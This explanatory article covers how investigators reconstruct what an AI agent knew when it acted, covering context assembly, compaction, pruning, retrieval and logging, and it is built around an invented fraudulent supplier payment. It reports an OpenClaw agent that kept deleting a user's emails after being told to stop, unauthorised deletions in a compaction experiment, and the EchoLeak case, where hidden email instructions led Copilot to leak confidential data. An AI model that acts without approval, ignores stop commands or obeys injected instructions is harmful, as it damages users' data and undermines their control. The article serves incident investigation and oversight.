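# Reconstructing what an AI agent knew when it made a decision

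## What it can mean to say an agent knew something

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software that lets it search, call tools and take actions such as sending an email, editing a file or paying a bill. When an agent does something harmful or disputed, people soon ask what it knew at the time. Engineers need the answer to repair the agent, incident reviewers need it to explain what happened, and courts need it because liability often depends on knowledge. The answer has to be reconstructed from records, and the methods for doing so are new. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) present what they believe is the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant, the open-source program OpenClaw. They say an investigator should aim to approximate the "knowledge state" that was active during the events.

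An agent's knowledge state is the information it held or could reach at a specified moment, together with how it held or could reach each item. The second part matters because people say "the agent knew" about situations that have little in common. An agent can have a knowledge state without having a mind. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts agents' errors under headings such as "observation" and "understanding", but uses these terms for observable flaws in behaviour, "without implying a human-like mental state".

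### One pass round the loop

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) describes the company's coding agent in enough detail for a reader to follow it step by step.

1. The software assembles the context, which is all the text and other input that the model gets for one call. For Codex this means standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the current folder, and then the user's message.
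2. The model takes this in as tokens (fragments of text turned into numbers) and generates more tokens. Often these are some reasoning and then either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for instance a command that lists the files in a folder.
3. The software runs the tool. The model only writes the request.
4. The software adds the reasoning, the request and the tool's output to the context, and calls the model again.

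The loop may run for hundreds of calls to the model, and it ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool request. Codex resends the whole history each time because the model retains nothing between calls. So in each call, a model can draw only on its context and its weights, which are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how it responds to any input.

Everything else has to enter the context, for example through memory files or retrieval. Memory files are notes that the agent or its user saves to disk for later sessions. OpenClaw puts one such file into the prompt automatically, but only instructs the agent to read the two most recent daily notes, which the agent may not do. Retrieval searches a store of documents and adds some of the results to the context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes a "just in time" version,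 in which the agent keeps only file paths, links and stored queries and loads the contents when it needs them.

An agent can also lose information during a session. Its model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, and long sessions reach that limit. The usual solution is compaction, in which the software replaces earlier parts of the session with a summary. In newer versions of Codex, the replacement includes an encrypted item, so the company running the agent cannot read everything that was kept.

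### An invented payment

In this invented case, a company's accounts agent handles supplier invoices. At 14:32 on 3 March it pays €48,000 to a supplier's "new" bank account, and the supplier never gets the money. Seven pieces of information are relevant to the payment.

- (A) The email giving the new account number is in the agent's context.
- (B) At 09:10 the agent read a warning about fake supplier emails. At 13:00 the software summarised the session, and the summary left the warning out.
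- (C) A fraud notice had been in the company's document index since 11:00. At 14:20 the agent ran a search that returned ten results. The notice ranked 14th.
- (D) The supplier's old account number was in a table that the agent could query. It did not query it.
- (E) A security officer's note about suspicious supplier emails sat in a folder closed to the agent.
- (F) On 4 March the company added a policy page banning such payments.
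- (G) In training, the model had learned that changed bank details often signal fraud.

Someone could use almost any of these to argue that the agent knew the payment was suspect, but "knew" would mean something different each time.

### In the context, or there earlier

The email is the simplest case because it was part of the input to the call that produced the payment, so the model had it in the most literal sense. But the email was fraudulent, so the agent had only a claim about a bank account and whatever in the message might have shown it was false. A document can also be only partly in the context. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026), a study of what agents do with notes from memory systems, distinguishes entries that reached the model whole from those cut short by a length limit. An engineer who finds the full email in the context can stop suspecting the search and storage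 software and look at what the model did with the text. A reviewer can conclude that the sender's address was available to the model. For a court, having the full email in the context is the closest an agent comes to actual knowledge, though only of what the email contained.

The 09:10 warning is a harder case, and a realistic one. In 2026 Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to archive or delete but to do nothing until told. Her inbox was big enough to trigger compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction", she wrote in a post that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, also relying on Yue's account, reports that the agent kept trying to delete emails after repeated commands to stop.

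Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, turned the episode into an experiment with a small open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing without approval before compaction. Afterwards it did so in 30, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. The instruction survived in only 25 sessions, so by subtraction there were 47 in which the agent lost it but still deleted nothing, and two in which the agent kept it and deleted without approval. Losing such an instruction makes the bad action much more likely, but the loss alone does not show what caused a particular deletion.

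How often such things get lost depends on the set-up. Across the wider test suite that Wang and colleagues built, summarisers kept 17% of planted constraints on average, mostly with smaller models and often with conversations stitched together from unrelated ones. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, looked at 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% of users' constraints made it into the next summary. Summaries dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, but about 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent can recover the build requirements from its own files, whereas a prohibition that someone stated once in conversation exists nowhere else. A warning about fake emails seems closer to such a prohibition. In their benchmark runs, the losses also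 compounded because each summary drew on earlier summaries that had already lost the rule.

So the agent read the warning at 09:10 but no longer had it at 14:32. The warning may still have left a trace. Xu and colleagues keep crediting later actions to a text after it has left the context, because an agent can still act on guidance it read earlier. If the accounts agent had written "phone suppliers about bank changes" into its plan at 09:15, the advice could have remained after the warning was gone. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) points out that a summary can also preserve a conclusion and remove the evidence needed to revise it. A line such as "supplier emails checked this morning" would be worse than no summary, because it would suggest the emails were fine and omit the warning.

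An engineer can keep warnings from being lost by storing them separately from the text being summarised. When Wang and colleagues extracted constraints separately and appended them after compaction, over 90% survived. A reviewer needs timestamps for when the agent read the warning and when the summary was made. A court would find it awkward to compare the agent to a forgetful clerk, because the warning was lost in software that the company had chosen to run.

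### Within reach

The fraud notice and the old account number never entered the context, but they were accessible, meaning that the agent had the permission and the means to obtain them before it paid. This definition needs some restraint, because an agent with a web browser can reach most of the internet, and a list of everything it might have looked up would be too long to be useful. The accounts agent is at fault because it could have found the old number with one query, and a change of account number is an obvious reason to make that query.

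In the case of the notice, the agent did search, but it got only ten results and the one that mattered ranked fourteenth. Its likely error was treating those ten as all there was. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of agents under growing contexts, includes a run in which a tool returned 100 products, none of them suitable, and the model concluded that it had scanned the full catalogue and that no suitable product existed. An engineer would respond to a miss like this by changing the ranking or the number of results returned.

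The agent never looked at the table, which could have happened in at least two ways. The model may not have registered internally that a check was needed, or it may have registered the need but not made the call. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) uses probes of models' internal states to distinguish these cases, and finds that internal recognition of the need for a tool does not always lead to a tool call. In *MIRAGE*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found something similar by observing behavior. Deep into a long conversation, one small open-weight model named a wrong source, or none, for 97% of answerable questions, and still did not use its retrieval tool. Better ranking would not fix this. The more reliable fix is to make the payment software compare account numbers itself.

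A reviewer will want to know whether the agent made a reasonable search that failed or did not search at all. For a court, either case raises the question of what the agent, or the company behind it, had reason to find out.

### Known to the company, or to nobody yet

The company had the information in the security officer's note, but the agent did not. Ezell and colleagues class inaccessible information as a contextual factor, separate from errors in the agent's own functioning. That seems right, because better reasoning would not have given the agent access to the folder. The engineer's question is about access settings. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a record that stores, at the start of each job, the permissions the agent ran under and the passages its search returned. With that record, a reviewer could establish in a minute or so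 that the agent had no access to the note. A court may care about the note far more than the reviewer does, because a company can be answerable for what its officer knew even if its agent could not have known it.

One part of a company's AI system can also have information that the agent making the decision lacks. Anthropic describes set-ups in which a sub-agent reads tens of thousands of tokens and gives the main agent a summary of one or two thousand. If a sub-agent had read the officer's note and left it out of its summary, the main agent would have made the payment without that information, even though another part of the company's software had it.

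The policy page is a simpler case. It did not exist on 3 March, so nobody could have known about it. It should be used to test the next version of the agent, not to judge this one, and a court would want to see its creation date. A reviewer who opens the policy folder a week later might still see a clear ban and hold the agent to it. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a benchmark of week-by-week business decisions under uncertainty, avoids a similar mistake by comparing each agent with a reference policy that is denied exactly the same information. An earlier benchmark used a reference that could see the truth. A reviewer who asks what a careful human clerk would have done should likewise assume that the clerk had seen neither the officer's note nor the policy page.

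### In the weights

No document the agent read that day said that changed bank details often signal fraud. That information was in the model's weights, where "knew" is ambiguous in another way. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) defines two terms. A model *encodes* a fact if it gets it right more than half the time on at least one prompt that closely resembles the text where the fact originally appeared. It *knows* the fact if it passes the same threshold on all four questions that test it, in two phrasings and in both directions (which band first played at this club, and at which club this band first played). On 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, the frontier models of the time encoded 95–98% but failed to recall 25–33% without first writing out reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models encoded but did not directly know.

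Those were specific facts, many of them obscure. The link between changed bank details and fraud is common knowledge, and a current model would almost certainly state it if asked. But nobody asked the agent when it was processing an invoice at 14:32, and it may not have used that knowledge unprompted. If a reviewer asks the model afterwards and gets the right answer, the reviewer learns that the model had the information, but not much about the payment. An engineer would do better to write a rule about changed bank details into the standing instructions than to rely on the model's recall. A court might see the link as something like the general knowledge of a trade, which is different from knowing that this email was a fake.

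### Having information and using it

Even if the warning had survived the 13:00 summary, the agent might not have acted on it. The most direct evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who took 8,000 recorded runs of a coding agent with three memory systems and worked out what each delivered note added to what the agent could already see. An AI judge then checked the agent's later actions for signs that it had used the note. Depending on the system, between 51% and 80% of the relevant notes went unused. A run's outcome did not show whether the agent had used a note either, since 23% of the runs in which a note helped still failed, and 5 of the 16 in which a note did harm succeeded. The exact percentages are uncertain because they rest on judgements about observed behaviour, without comparison runs in which the note was missing, but the gap between relevant notes and notes used is too wide for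 that to matter much. The inbox experiment also suggests that an agent may not act on information it has, since restating the instruction after compaction reduced the sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13 but did not eliminate them.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that models reason less well over long inputs, even when they can still retrieve the relevant evidence and the added text is only whitespace. An email that is still readable in the context can have less influence on an agent's decision at the end of a long session than it would have had at the start.

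Readers can also easily credit an agent with using information it did not use. In the MIRAGE experiments, one model gave the right answer to 47% of answerable questions late in a long conversation, but gave both the right answer and the right source for only 18%. Vispute and Kadam give the example of two runs of a diagnostic agent that make the same check, one because the agent planned to test each layer in order and the other because an error message suggested it.

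The four headings that Ezell and colleagues use give four possible explanations for the same €48,000 bank transfer. The agent may have overlooked the odd sender address in the email (observation). It may have registered the address without connecting it to fraud (understanding). It may have made the connection and paid anyway because the invoice was overdue (decision-making), or decided to hold the payment and then called the wrong tool (action execution). The context is identical in all four cases, so a reviewer who has recovered only the context cannot yet choose between them. An engineer would fix each one differently, and a court may treat a danger that the agent's reasoning identified and overrode very differently from one that never figured in it.

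## Recovering the text the model received

The software that assembles the context for each call may not keep a copy of it. An investigator may therefore have to rebuild the text the model had when it paid the €48,000, using files that the software saved for other purposes. The result is sometimes exact, but more often it has gaps, and the investigator has to work out whether the disputed item could have been in one of them.

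### What a complete record holds

A complete record of one call is a copy of everything the software sent, plus enough detail to identify the model's weights and to connect the call with what happened next. For the call that produced the payment, it would hold:

- the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the software puts ahead of the conversation
- the full description of every tool on offer
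- the conversation history as the software sent it, with tool outputs, summaries and any placeholders for text it had removed
- memory files and other documents that the software inserted, in the version it inserted
- the exact model, under both the name the company requested and the name the provider reported back, which may be more specific
- the sampling settings, such as the temperature (how much chance enters the choice of each token) and the random seed, if there was one
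- the time of the call, and identifiers that tie it to a session and to the payment

Ezell and colleagues ask for more than this, because they want to explain why an incident happened as well as what the model received. They want activity logs, system documentation and details of the system's tools. The logs should cover each component separately, including the filters and parsing code around the model. If a filter had removed the sender's address from the supplier's email, the model's log would contain an email with no address, and an investigator would need the filter's log to find out why. The documentation should include a history of changes, so that the investigator can see whether someone replaced the summariser a week before the payment.

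Much of this information is confidential, so Ezell and colleagues propose that a company's incident report include redacted logs, the exact model and system version, and harmless settings such as the temperature. The company would keep the complete inputs and outputs for investigators who request them. A severe incident could also justify giving investigators the code around the model, or access to the same version of the model in the same environment.

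Their case study is EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant disclose confidential data. The public advisories do not make clear whether Copilot mistook the hidden commands for its user's request, or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, Ezell and colleagues would want the email as Copilot ingested it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the reasoning traces and the change log for Copilot's defences. Having the email as ingested matters for the accounts agent too, because a mail program may not display hidden text. An investigator who opens the supplier's email in an inbox could be reading something different from what the model received.

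### How a saved chat differs from the request

The saved conversation is a good place to start, but a chat window can leave out much of it. In OpenClaw, Gruber and Hilgert found that the transcript on disk held tool details and intermediate reasoning that, with some model providers, the user never saw. Even the transcript differs from the request sent to the model, because the software adds and removes text before sending it.

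Some of the text the model receives is never part of the conversation. OpenClaw's *System prompt* documentation explains that the program builds a new system prompt for every run and inserts, among other things, the working directory, the user's local date and time, and a set of files from the agent's workspace. One version of *System prompt* gives default limits of 20,000 characters per file and 150,000 in total. When the files exceed a limit, the software cuts the text and leaves a marker, so a rule near the end of a long instruction file could be on disk without reaching the model. Sub-agents get only two of the files, and add-on code can swap one file for another just before the model call.

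Nous Research's *Prompt Assembly* describes how an agent called Hermes keeps a cached system prompt separate from additions that it makes only when it calls the model. Someone who recovered only the cached prompt would miss those additions.

Removals are more likely to mislead, because the transcript can look complete. OpenClaw's *Session pruning* describes how the program trims old content from what it sends the model without altering the transcript on disk. It waits until the provider's temporary cache of the prompt has expired, by default after five minutes, then shortens oversized old tool results to their beginning and end and replaces others with a placeholder. It can also replace older images with a note saying it removed them, so a model that once received a scanned invoice may later have only the note.

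If the accounts agent had fetched the 09:10 warning with a mail tool, pruning could have removed the text from the model's view long before the 13:00 summary, even though the transcript still showed it in full. An investigator needs to know which model provider the agent used, because OpenClaw turns pruning on automatically for Anthropic's models and leaves it off for others unless someone changes the setting. The software version also matters, because a different version of OpenClaw's *Session pruning* describes a hidden marker in the transcript that preserves the trimmed view so that the program can restore it after a restart. An investigator might use that marker to recover what pruning removed, but without it the transcript gives only an upper limit on the conversation text the model received.

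### The OpenClaw study

Gruber and Hilgert tested what an investigator can recover from such a program. They first read OpenClaw's source code to learn where it might store data. Then they installed version 2026.2.2-3 on a Debian Linux virtual machine and saved an image of the whole disk. They performed one action, such as sending a message, adding a calendar event or starting a sub-agent, and saved another image. A script compared each pair of images and listed every file that the action had created, deleted, renamed or changed, or whose timestamps it had updated. Finally, they filtered out the operating system's background activity and checked the recovered contents against what they had typed in.

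In a real case, nobody has a "before" image. But the laboratory work produces a catalogue of where each trace is stored and what it means, which an investigator can apply to a single disk seized after the event.

Nearly all the traces were in one hidden folder in the user's home directory. The session transcripts were the richest source. They hold the user's messages, the model's replies, model changes, any reasoning the provider released, and each tool call, linked to its result by an identifier. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript. The folder also contained the settings file and older copies of it, the agent's persona and memory files, daily notes, a search index over those notes, uploaded files, and records of scheduled tasks and sub-agents. Runtime logs were stored elsewhere, and OpenClaw deletes them after 24 hours.

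Gruber and Hilgert sort this evidence into five "planes":

- reasoning and cognition, which covers the model's reasoning traces
- identity and configuration, which covers how someone set the agent up and what it could do
- knowledge and recall, which covers what it accumulated while running
- communication, which covers who exchanged what with the agent and what each party could see
- actions and effects, which covers what it did

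The classification is intended as a checklist, and an investigator needs most of it to work out what the agent knew. The context at 14:32 would have combined a system prompt and tool descriptions (configuration), a memory file (knowledge), the supplier's email (communication) and the results of earlier tool calls (actions). No single file on the disk corresponds to that context.

### Approximating a past knowledge state

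Gruber and Hilgert propose recovering each ingredient as it stood at the time and then putting them together. Settings are the easiest to recover. OpenClaw's backup copies of the settings file have a last-modified date, so the investigator takes the latest copy that precedes the event and assumes it was in force. Comparing consecutive copies shows what changed between them.

Tool descriptions are harder to recover because OpenClaw did not explicitly log which capabilities the agent had. The runtime logs did contain snapshots of the tools available to the model, usually written just after a run began. The snapshots don't include the session they belong to, so the investigator has to match them by time, and has to retrieve the logs before they expire.

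Memory files change as the agent works, and the disk holds only the latest version. Earlier versions can sometimes be recovered from the transcript, which recorded the operation and the text involved whenever the agent used its own tools to read, write or edit a file. An investigator can step through these records to rebuild the file as it stood at 14:32. OpenClaw may also have kept a report of which files it inserted into the prompt and how many characters it took from each. If the report survives, the investigator can check the reconstruction against it, since a rebuilt file of the wrong length is probably the wrong version. But Gruber and Hilgert found the report unreliable, because it could be missing or describe only the most recent state.

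Compaction entries in the transcript complete the picture by marking the points where OpenClaw summarised the conversation.

After all this, Gruber and Hilgert still did not have the context, because OpenClaw did not store the text it had assembled and sent. They had only the material that had probably gone into it. That will be enough for many disputes. For example, establishing that an email was in the session doesn't require the exact wording of the tool descriptions. The missing text becomes a problem when the case depends on one sentence in one file.

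Edits from outside the agent make that problem worse. The transcript records only changes that the agent made with its own tools, so it shows nothing when a person edits a memory file in a text editor. Suppose that on 4 March someone at the company published the new ban on such payments as a policy page and also pasted it into the agent's instruction file. An investigator who copied the disk a week later would find the ban in a file that OpenClaw inserts into every session, and no sign in the transcript that it had ever been absent. The file's modification date would help, but it gives only the latest change. If a colleague corrected a typo on 6 March, the date would no longer show when the ban was added.

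An investigator can still infer some outside edits. If the agent read the file on 2 March and again on 5 March, and a paragraph appeared only in the second reading, someone else added it between those dates, unless the transcript shows the agent adding it. The two readings would not show whether the paragraph was in the file on 3 March. A company avoids this problem if it keeps its instruction files under version control, with a dated copy of every change.

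The finding that the context was unrecoverable applies to the version studied, and OpenClaw has changed since. OpenClaw's *Trajectory bundles* describes a "flight recorder" for each session that can show which prompt, system prompt and tools the software sent to the model. Users can export the recording as a redacted bundle, though an investigator would want the unredacted original in case the redaction removed the disputed text. An optional add-on, ClawHub's *Prompt Logger*, writes every complete request to disk. Software can therefore keep the full context without much trouble, and the investigator should first ask whether anything of this kind was running on 3 March.

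### Poorer traces in other systems

OpenClaw leaves an unusually large amount of evidence to recover. Gruber and Hilgert compare it with two systems examined in earlier forensic studies: AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building teams of agents, and the ChatGPT mobile app, which they treat as a chat program without agent capabilities.

| Type of evidence | OpenClaw | AutoGen | ChatGPT app |
|---|---|---|---|
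| Reasoning and cognition | Reasoning text or summaries, changes of model | Fragments of replies in the computer's working memory | Model version only |
| Identity and configuration | Settings, persona files, credentials | Agent definitions, system prompt and model settings in source code | Preferences, custom instructions, account details |
| Knowledge and recall | Memory files, daily notes, search index | Conversation in working memory only | Saved conversations |
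| Communication | Messages from several channels, attachments | Encrypted network traffic to OpenAI | Messages, voice recordings, uploaded files |
| Actions and effects | Tool calls with results, scheduled tasks, sub-agents | No structured records | Almost nothing |

If the accounts agent had run on AutoGen with no extra logging, the company could say how it had configured the agent but hardly anything about what the agent read on the day. Some of the gaps in the AutoGen evidence come from how it was investigated. According to Gruber and Hilgert, the researchers who studied AutoGen did not include reasoning traces or structured action records among the categories they looked for, and they did not try to decrypt the network traffic. AutoGen's developers had also deprecated its runtime logging, which explains more of the missing evidence. With the ChatGPT app, the processing probably took place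 on OpenAI's servers, and an investigator can recover the conversation from a phone but not the request that those servers assembled from it.

### What logging captures, and what it leaves out by default

A company that wants better evidence than whatever happens to be on a disk has to log the agent's activity deliberately. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, review 90 studies and distinguish three levels of logging. Execution-level logging connects all the events of one run. Invocation-level logging captures each call to a model or a tool. Communication-level logging follows messages and handovers between agents or between parts of a system.

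The payment case needs at least the first two. A log of the 14:32 call alone would show what the model received then, but an investigator also has to connect that call to the 09:10 reading and the 13:00 summary. If a sub-agent had read the warning, only communication-level records would show whether it passed the warning on. The survey finds coverage least consistent here. Existing tools record what happens inside one agent well but are less reliable at preserving how activities in different agents connect.

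The survey also finds that most approaches keep inputs, results and timings, but few keep the agent's reasoning or the permissions it acted under. The record proposed by Vispute and Kadam is among the exceptions. When the original log omits the reasoning or permissions, later analysts can only infer them.

Where the logging software sits also affects how much an investigator can trust it. Most tools run inside the agent's own program, so they have access to details such as which step of a plan the agent was on. A few instead intercept traffic at the program's boundary. AgentSight, for example, observes exchanges with the model from outside the application, at the point where the software encrypts them. The boundary seems the better place to recover what the model received, because by then the program has finished adding and trimming text. But a request captured there carries less information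 about which agent sent it and why, and only a few of the approaches in the survey combine logging inside the program with logging at the boundary.

Many companies will have whatever their monitoring tools record by default. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines a widely supported standard for how software should describe its own operations. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specify what to record for each model call. The operation name and provider are required, and the model, token counts and settings such as temperature should be recorded where available. The system instructions, the messages in both directions, the tool definitions, and the arguments and results of tool calls are optional and are not recorded by default.

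The default record of the payment would therefore show, roughly, that at 14:32 the agent called a certain model at a certain temperature, sent it 41,200 tokens, got 310 back after six seconds, and then ran a tool called "make payment". It would not contain the email, the summary or even the account number.

OpenTelemetry's reasons are sound enough. Prompts are often large and contain personal and confidential data, and storing them can conflict with privacy rules. For systems in live use with such data, it recommends keeping the content in a separate store with its own access controls and putting only a reference in the log. Someone has to choose to capture the content, though. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows how to do this in Microsoft's VS Code Copilot, where telemetry and content capture are separate settings. A company could easily turn on only telemetry, see activity on its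 dashboard, and discover after an incident that it has no text.

The conventions are still in development. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026, had no official release by 21 August, and still left content capture optional. AAIF's *Agent observability* describes tracing as increasingly available in open agent software, though its maturity varies. An investigator should ask which version a company used and what it had switched on, because a company that uses OpenTelemetry may have recorded everything or almost nothing.

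### Showing that the email was there

If the company stored the full request for the 14:32 call, the investigator only has to match the request's identifier to the payment and check that it contains the complete, unaltered email. If there is only a transcript, the strength of the evidence depends on timing. An email the agent fetched at 14:30 was almost certainly still in the context two minutes later, because no compaction happened in between and pruning targets older results.

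Even without any of the text, an investigator can infer from the payment that the new account number was in the agent's context, because a model cannot guess a bank account number. But if the agent had read the email in the morning, the 13:00 summary might have contained a line such as "pay the supplier at the new account", followed by the number. The payment would look the same, but the odd sender address would no longer have been in the context at 14:32. To show that the agent had the evidence of fraud, an investigator has to show that the email was in its context, not only the account number.

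### Showing that the warning was absent

Proving that something was missing is harder, because the investigator has to rule out every route by which it could have come back. With the full 14:32 request, the investigator can search for the warning's wording and then read the whole text, including the system prompt and memory files, for paraphrases. But a logging tool that follows the OpenTelemetry conventions may filter or truncate messages, so text missing from the log may still have reached the model. And if the request contains an encrypted item, as newer versions of Codex produce after compaction, the company can only say that the warning was absent from the part it can read.

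With a transcript instead of the request, the argument takes five steps.

1. Find the tool result from 09:10 and establish what the warning said and whether the agent received all of it.
2. Find the 13:00 compaction entry and read the summary. Compaction may leave recent messages as they were, so check that the 09:10 message falls in the part that the summary replaced.
3. Go through everything between 13:00 and 14:32 for another copy, such as a colleague's reply that quoted the warning, a search result or a sub-agent's report.
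4. Rebuild the memory and instruction files as they stood at 14:32, in case the agent or a person had saved the warning there.
5. Compare the size of the reconstruction with the number of input tokens that the provider reported.

The fifth step is useful because token counts often survive when the text does not. OpenClaw's transcripts include them, and OpenTelemetry recommends recording them. A sharp fall in the count between the last call before 13:00 and the first one after it would confirm that the summary had taken effect. In principle, the counts could also show whether the context included the warning. If the rebuilt context comes to 41,200 tokens without the warning and 41,500 with it, and the provider reported 41,200, the warning was very probably absent. Investigators will seldom get an exact match, though, because they would need to use the right method of counting tokens and recover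 almost every inserted character. With a discrepancy of a few hundred tokens, they couldn't tell whether the warning was there.

The fourth step is the weakest, for the reason Gruber and Hilgert give. If anyone could have edited the instruction files by hand, the investigator cannot use the transcript to rule out that one of them contained the warning. The investigator then needs backups of those files, or testimony from the people who had access to them.

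Sometimes the company has discarded the morning's messages and only the summary survives. The investigator can still establish what the model had from the morning's conversation at 14:32, because the model received the summary in place of those messages. If the summary contains no warning, that conversation supplied none. The third to fifth steps are still necessary. However, the investigator cannot tell from the summary whether the warning ever reached the model in the morning, or whether it arrived whole, and so cannot distinguish an agent that never received a warning from one whose software discarded it. A mail server's log might show that the agent's account opened the message at 09:10, but this would establish only that the mail tool had it. The investigator also cannot check the summary's own statements. A line such as "supplier emails checked this morning" would be evidence of what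 the model received in the afternoon, but very poor evidence that the agent had checked anything.

The opposite gap, in which the morning's messages survive but the 13:00 summary is missing or encrypted, does more damage. The investigator can prove that the agent read the warning, but not that the warning was later lost from its context. The survival rates from the inbox experiment and the real coding sessions do not help much, because neither describes how this company's summariser handled this conversation. Running the summariser again on the same messages would show what it might have written, but the new summary could differ from the original. The investigator would have to report that the agent had read a warning about fake supplier emails that morning, and that it is unknown whether the warning was in its context at the time of the payment.

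## Recovering search results and tool outputs, and what the agent could have found

The supplier's email and the 09:10 warning entered the accounts agent's context at some point. The fraud notice, the supplier's old account number, the security officer's note and the policy page never did, so even a perfect copy of the context would show only that they were missing. To find out why, an investigator needs records from outside the model that show what the search tool returned, what the supplier table contained, which folders the agent could open, and when each document was created.

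### How a search arrives at ten results

Almost any step in the agent's 14:20 search could have kept the fraud notice out of the results. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the guide to the company's hosted search service, documents most of these steps. Before any search, the service splits each document into chunks, by default 800 tokens long with 400 tokens of overlap between neighbours. An embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and the embeddings go into an index. The search itself has six steps, and each produces something worth saving.

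1. The model writes a query, which the service may rewrite. In OpenAI's example, a sentence asking for the height of the main office building becomes "primary office building height". Save both versions.
2. The embedding model turns the query into numbers. Save the model's name and version.
3. A filter excludes some documents, for instance those outside a date range or closed to this user. Save the filter.
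4. A ranker scores the remaining chunks by how close they are to the query, sometimes combining this with keyword matching. Save the scores, the ranker and the version of the index.
5. A cut-off removes chunks below a minimum score and then everything beyond a maximum number. OpenAI's default maximum is ten, and users can raise it to 50. Save both limits.
6. The software inserts some or all of the remaining text into the context. Save the text that the search returned and the text that the software inserted, because they may differ.

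*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "retrieval provenance" for a record of the retrieved chunks, their source documents and scores, and the access filter. The record also includes the embedding model's version, because scores from different embedding models are not comparable. Copying the settings is not always enough to reproduce a search. For example, if a company leaves the ranker on "auto" in OpenAI's older Assistants interface, OpenAI chooses the ranker.

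With these records, an investigator can check whether the fraud notice passed the filter and what score a chunk needed to make the top ten. But the records would not show that the notice ranked 14th, because the search discarded everything after the tenth result. To learn its rank, the investigator needs a log of the lower-ranked candidates or has to repeat the search.

### Repeating the search later

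Repeating a search can return different results if the index or embedding model has changed. Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025) measured how much in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*. When they kept the documents, embeddings and random seeds fixed, five runs gave identical results on every type of index they tested. Then they ran 100 queries on an index of about 7,920 documents, added about 1,980 more, and ran the same queries again. On average, about 80% of the original top 50 results were still in the top 50. The figure varied by query, from 64% to 92% on one type of index. Changing the embedding model had a much larger effect. Any two of the three models tested shared only 43–54% of their top 50 results.

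So if an investigator repeats the 14:20 search a week later, the notice might come 17th, or 9th if someone has deleted a few documents. But in the test with added documents, those that appeared in both lists kept the same order, and the new ones only pushed others out. An investigator could therefore ask for a longer list, remove everything added after 14:20, and get something close to the original ranking. This would work only if the embedding model was the same and nobody had deleted or edited the older documents. It is also less reliable for searches that use keywords, because keyword scores usually depend on how common a word is across the whole collection.

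Saving the results at the time is much easier, but many companies will not have done so. Under the OpenTelemetry conventions, the query text and the list of retrieved documents are both optional. A company that opts in should get at least an identifier and a score for each document, but these do not include the text. According to OpenAI's *File search*, the hosted search tool does not return its search results unless the company asks for them. A sample response from OpenAI includes the query and the names of the files the model cited, but the field for search results is empty. The list of sources behind a web search is also optional. If the accounts agent had used the file search tool with its default settings, the company could prove that a search took place at 14:20 but might not know what it returned.

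### Why a link is not enough

Suppose the log holds the identifiers of the ten documents, and one of them is the company's guide to supplier payments. The investigator opens the guide and finds a paragraph telling staff to phone the supplier about any change of bank details. If someone added that paragraph on 5 March, after the agent retrieved the guide, the agent received a version that didn't mention bank details at all. Because the link opens the current version, the investigator could wrongly conclude that the agent had the instruction and ignored it.

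Web pages raise the same problem, and hosted search tools can make it worse. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a company using the tool receives each page's address, title and date of last update in readable form, but the page's text is encrypted. The company can send the encrypted text back in later requests for the model to reuse, but it can read only the passages quoted in citations, which are up to 150 characters each. To know later what a page contained, the company has to save its own copy at the time, and even that copy could differ slightly from what the search tool fetched.

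Some newer systems deal with this by recording the version as well as the address. *ContextNest* (2026) logs the version number of every document an agent reads, when the document was last edited, and when the agent read it. For live data, such as a list of open support tickets, it stores a hash of the result. A hash is a short code computed from content, and any change to the content produces a different code. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), an open-source research assistant, treats a citation as a claim about the file as it was when the citation was written. It uses hashes to mark each file as current, stale or unverified, and doesn't treat a matching size and modification date as proof that the file is unchanged.

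A hash can confirm that a surviving copy is the right one, but nobody can rebuild a lost document from it, so the company also has to keep the old versions. OpenAI lets users set an expiry date on a searchable collection, after which the service deletes the indexed files in it. If the accounts agent's collection had expired before anyone noticed the missing €48,000, the document identifiers in the log would refer to deleted files.

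### What the supplier table held at 14:32

Databases have a similar weakness, because an update normally overwrites the old value. A table can avoid this by recording two periods for each fact. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains them using a Friday deadline. Valid time is the period when the deadline really was Friday. Transaction time is the period when the agent's memory store contained that deadline. Each entry has four timestamps, for the start and end of each period.

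The difference matters when the company learns something late. Suppose the supplier phones on 5 March to say that it did change banks on 1 March, but to an account ending in 7730, unconnected to the fraudster's. The company, which had always paid an account ending in 4471, corrects its table during the call.

| Account | Valid from | Valid to | Recorded at | Superseded at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| …4471 | 10 Jan 2024 | (open) | 12 Jan 2024, 09:00 | 5 March 2026, 10:15 |
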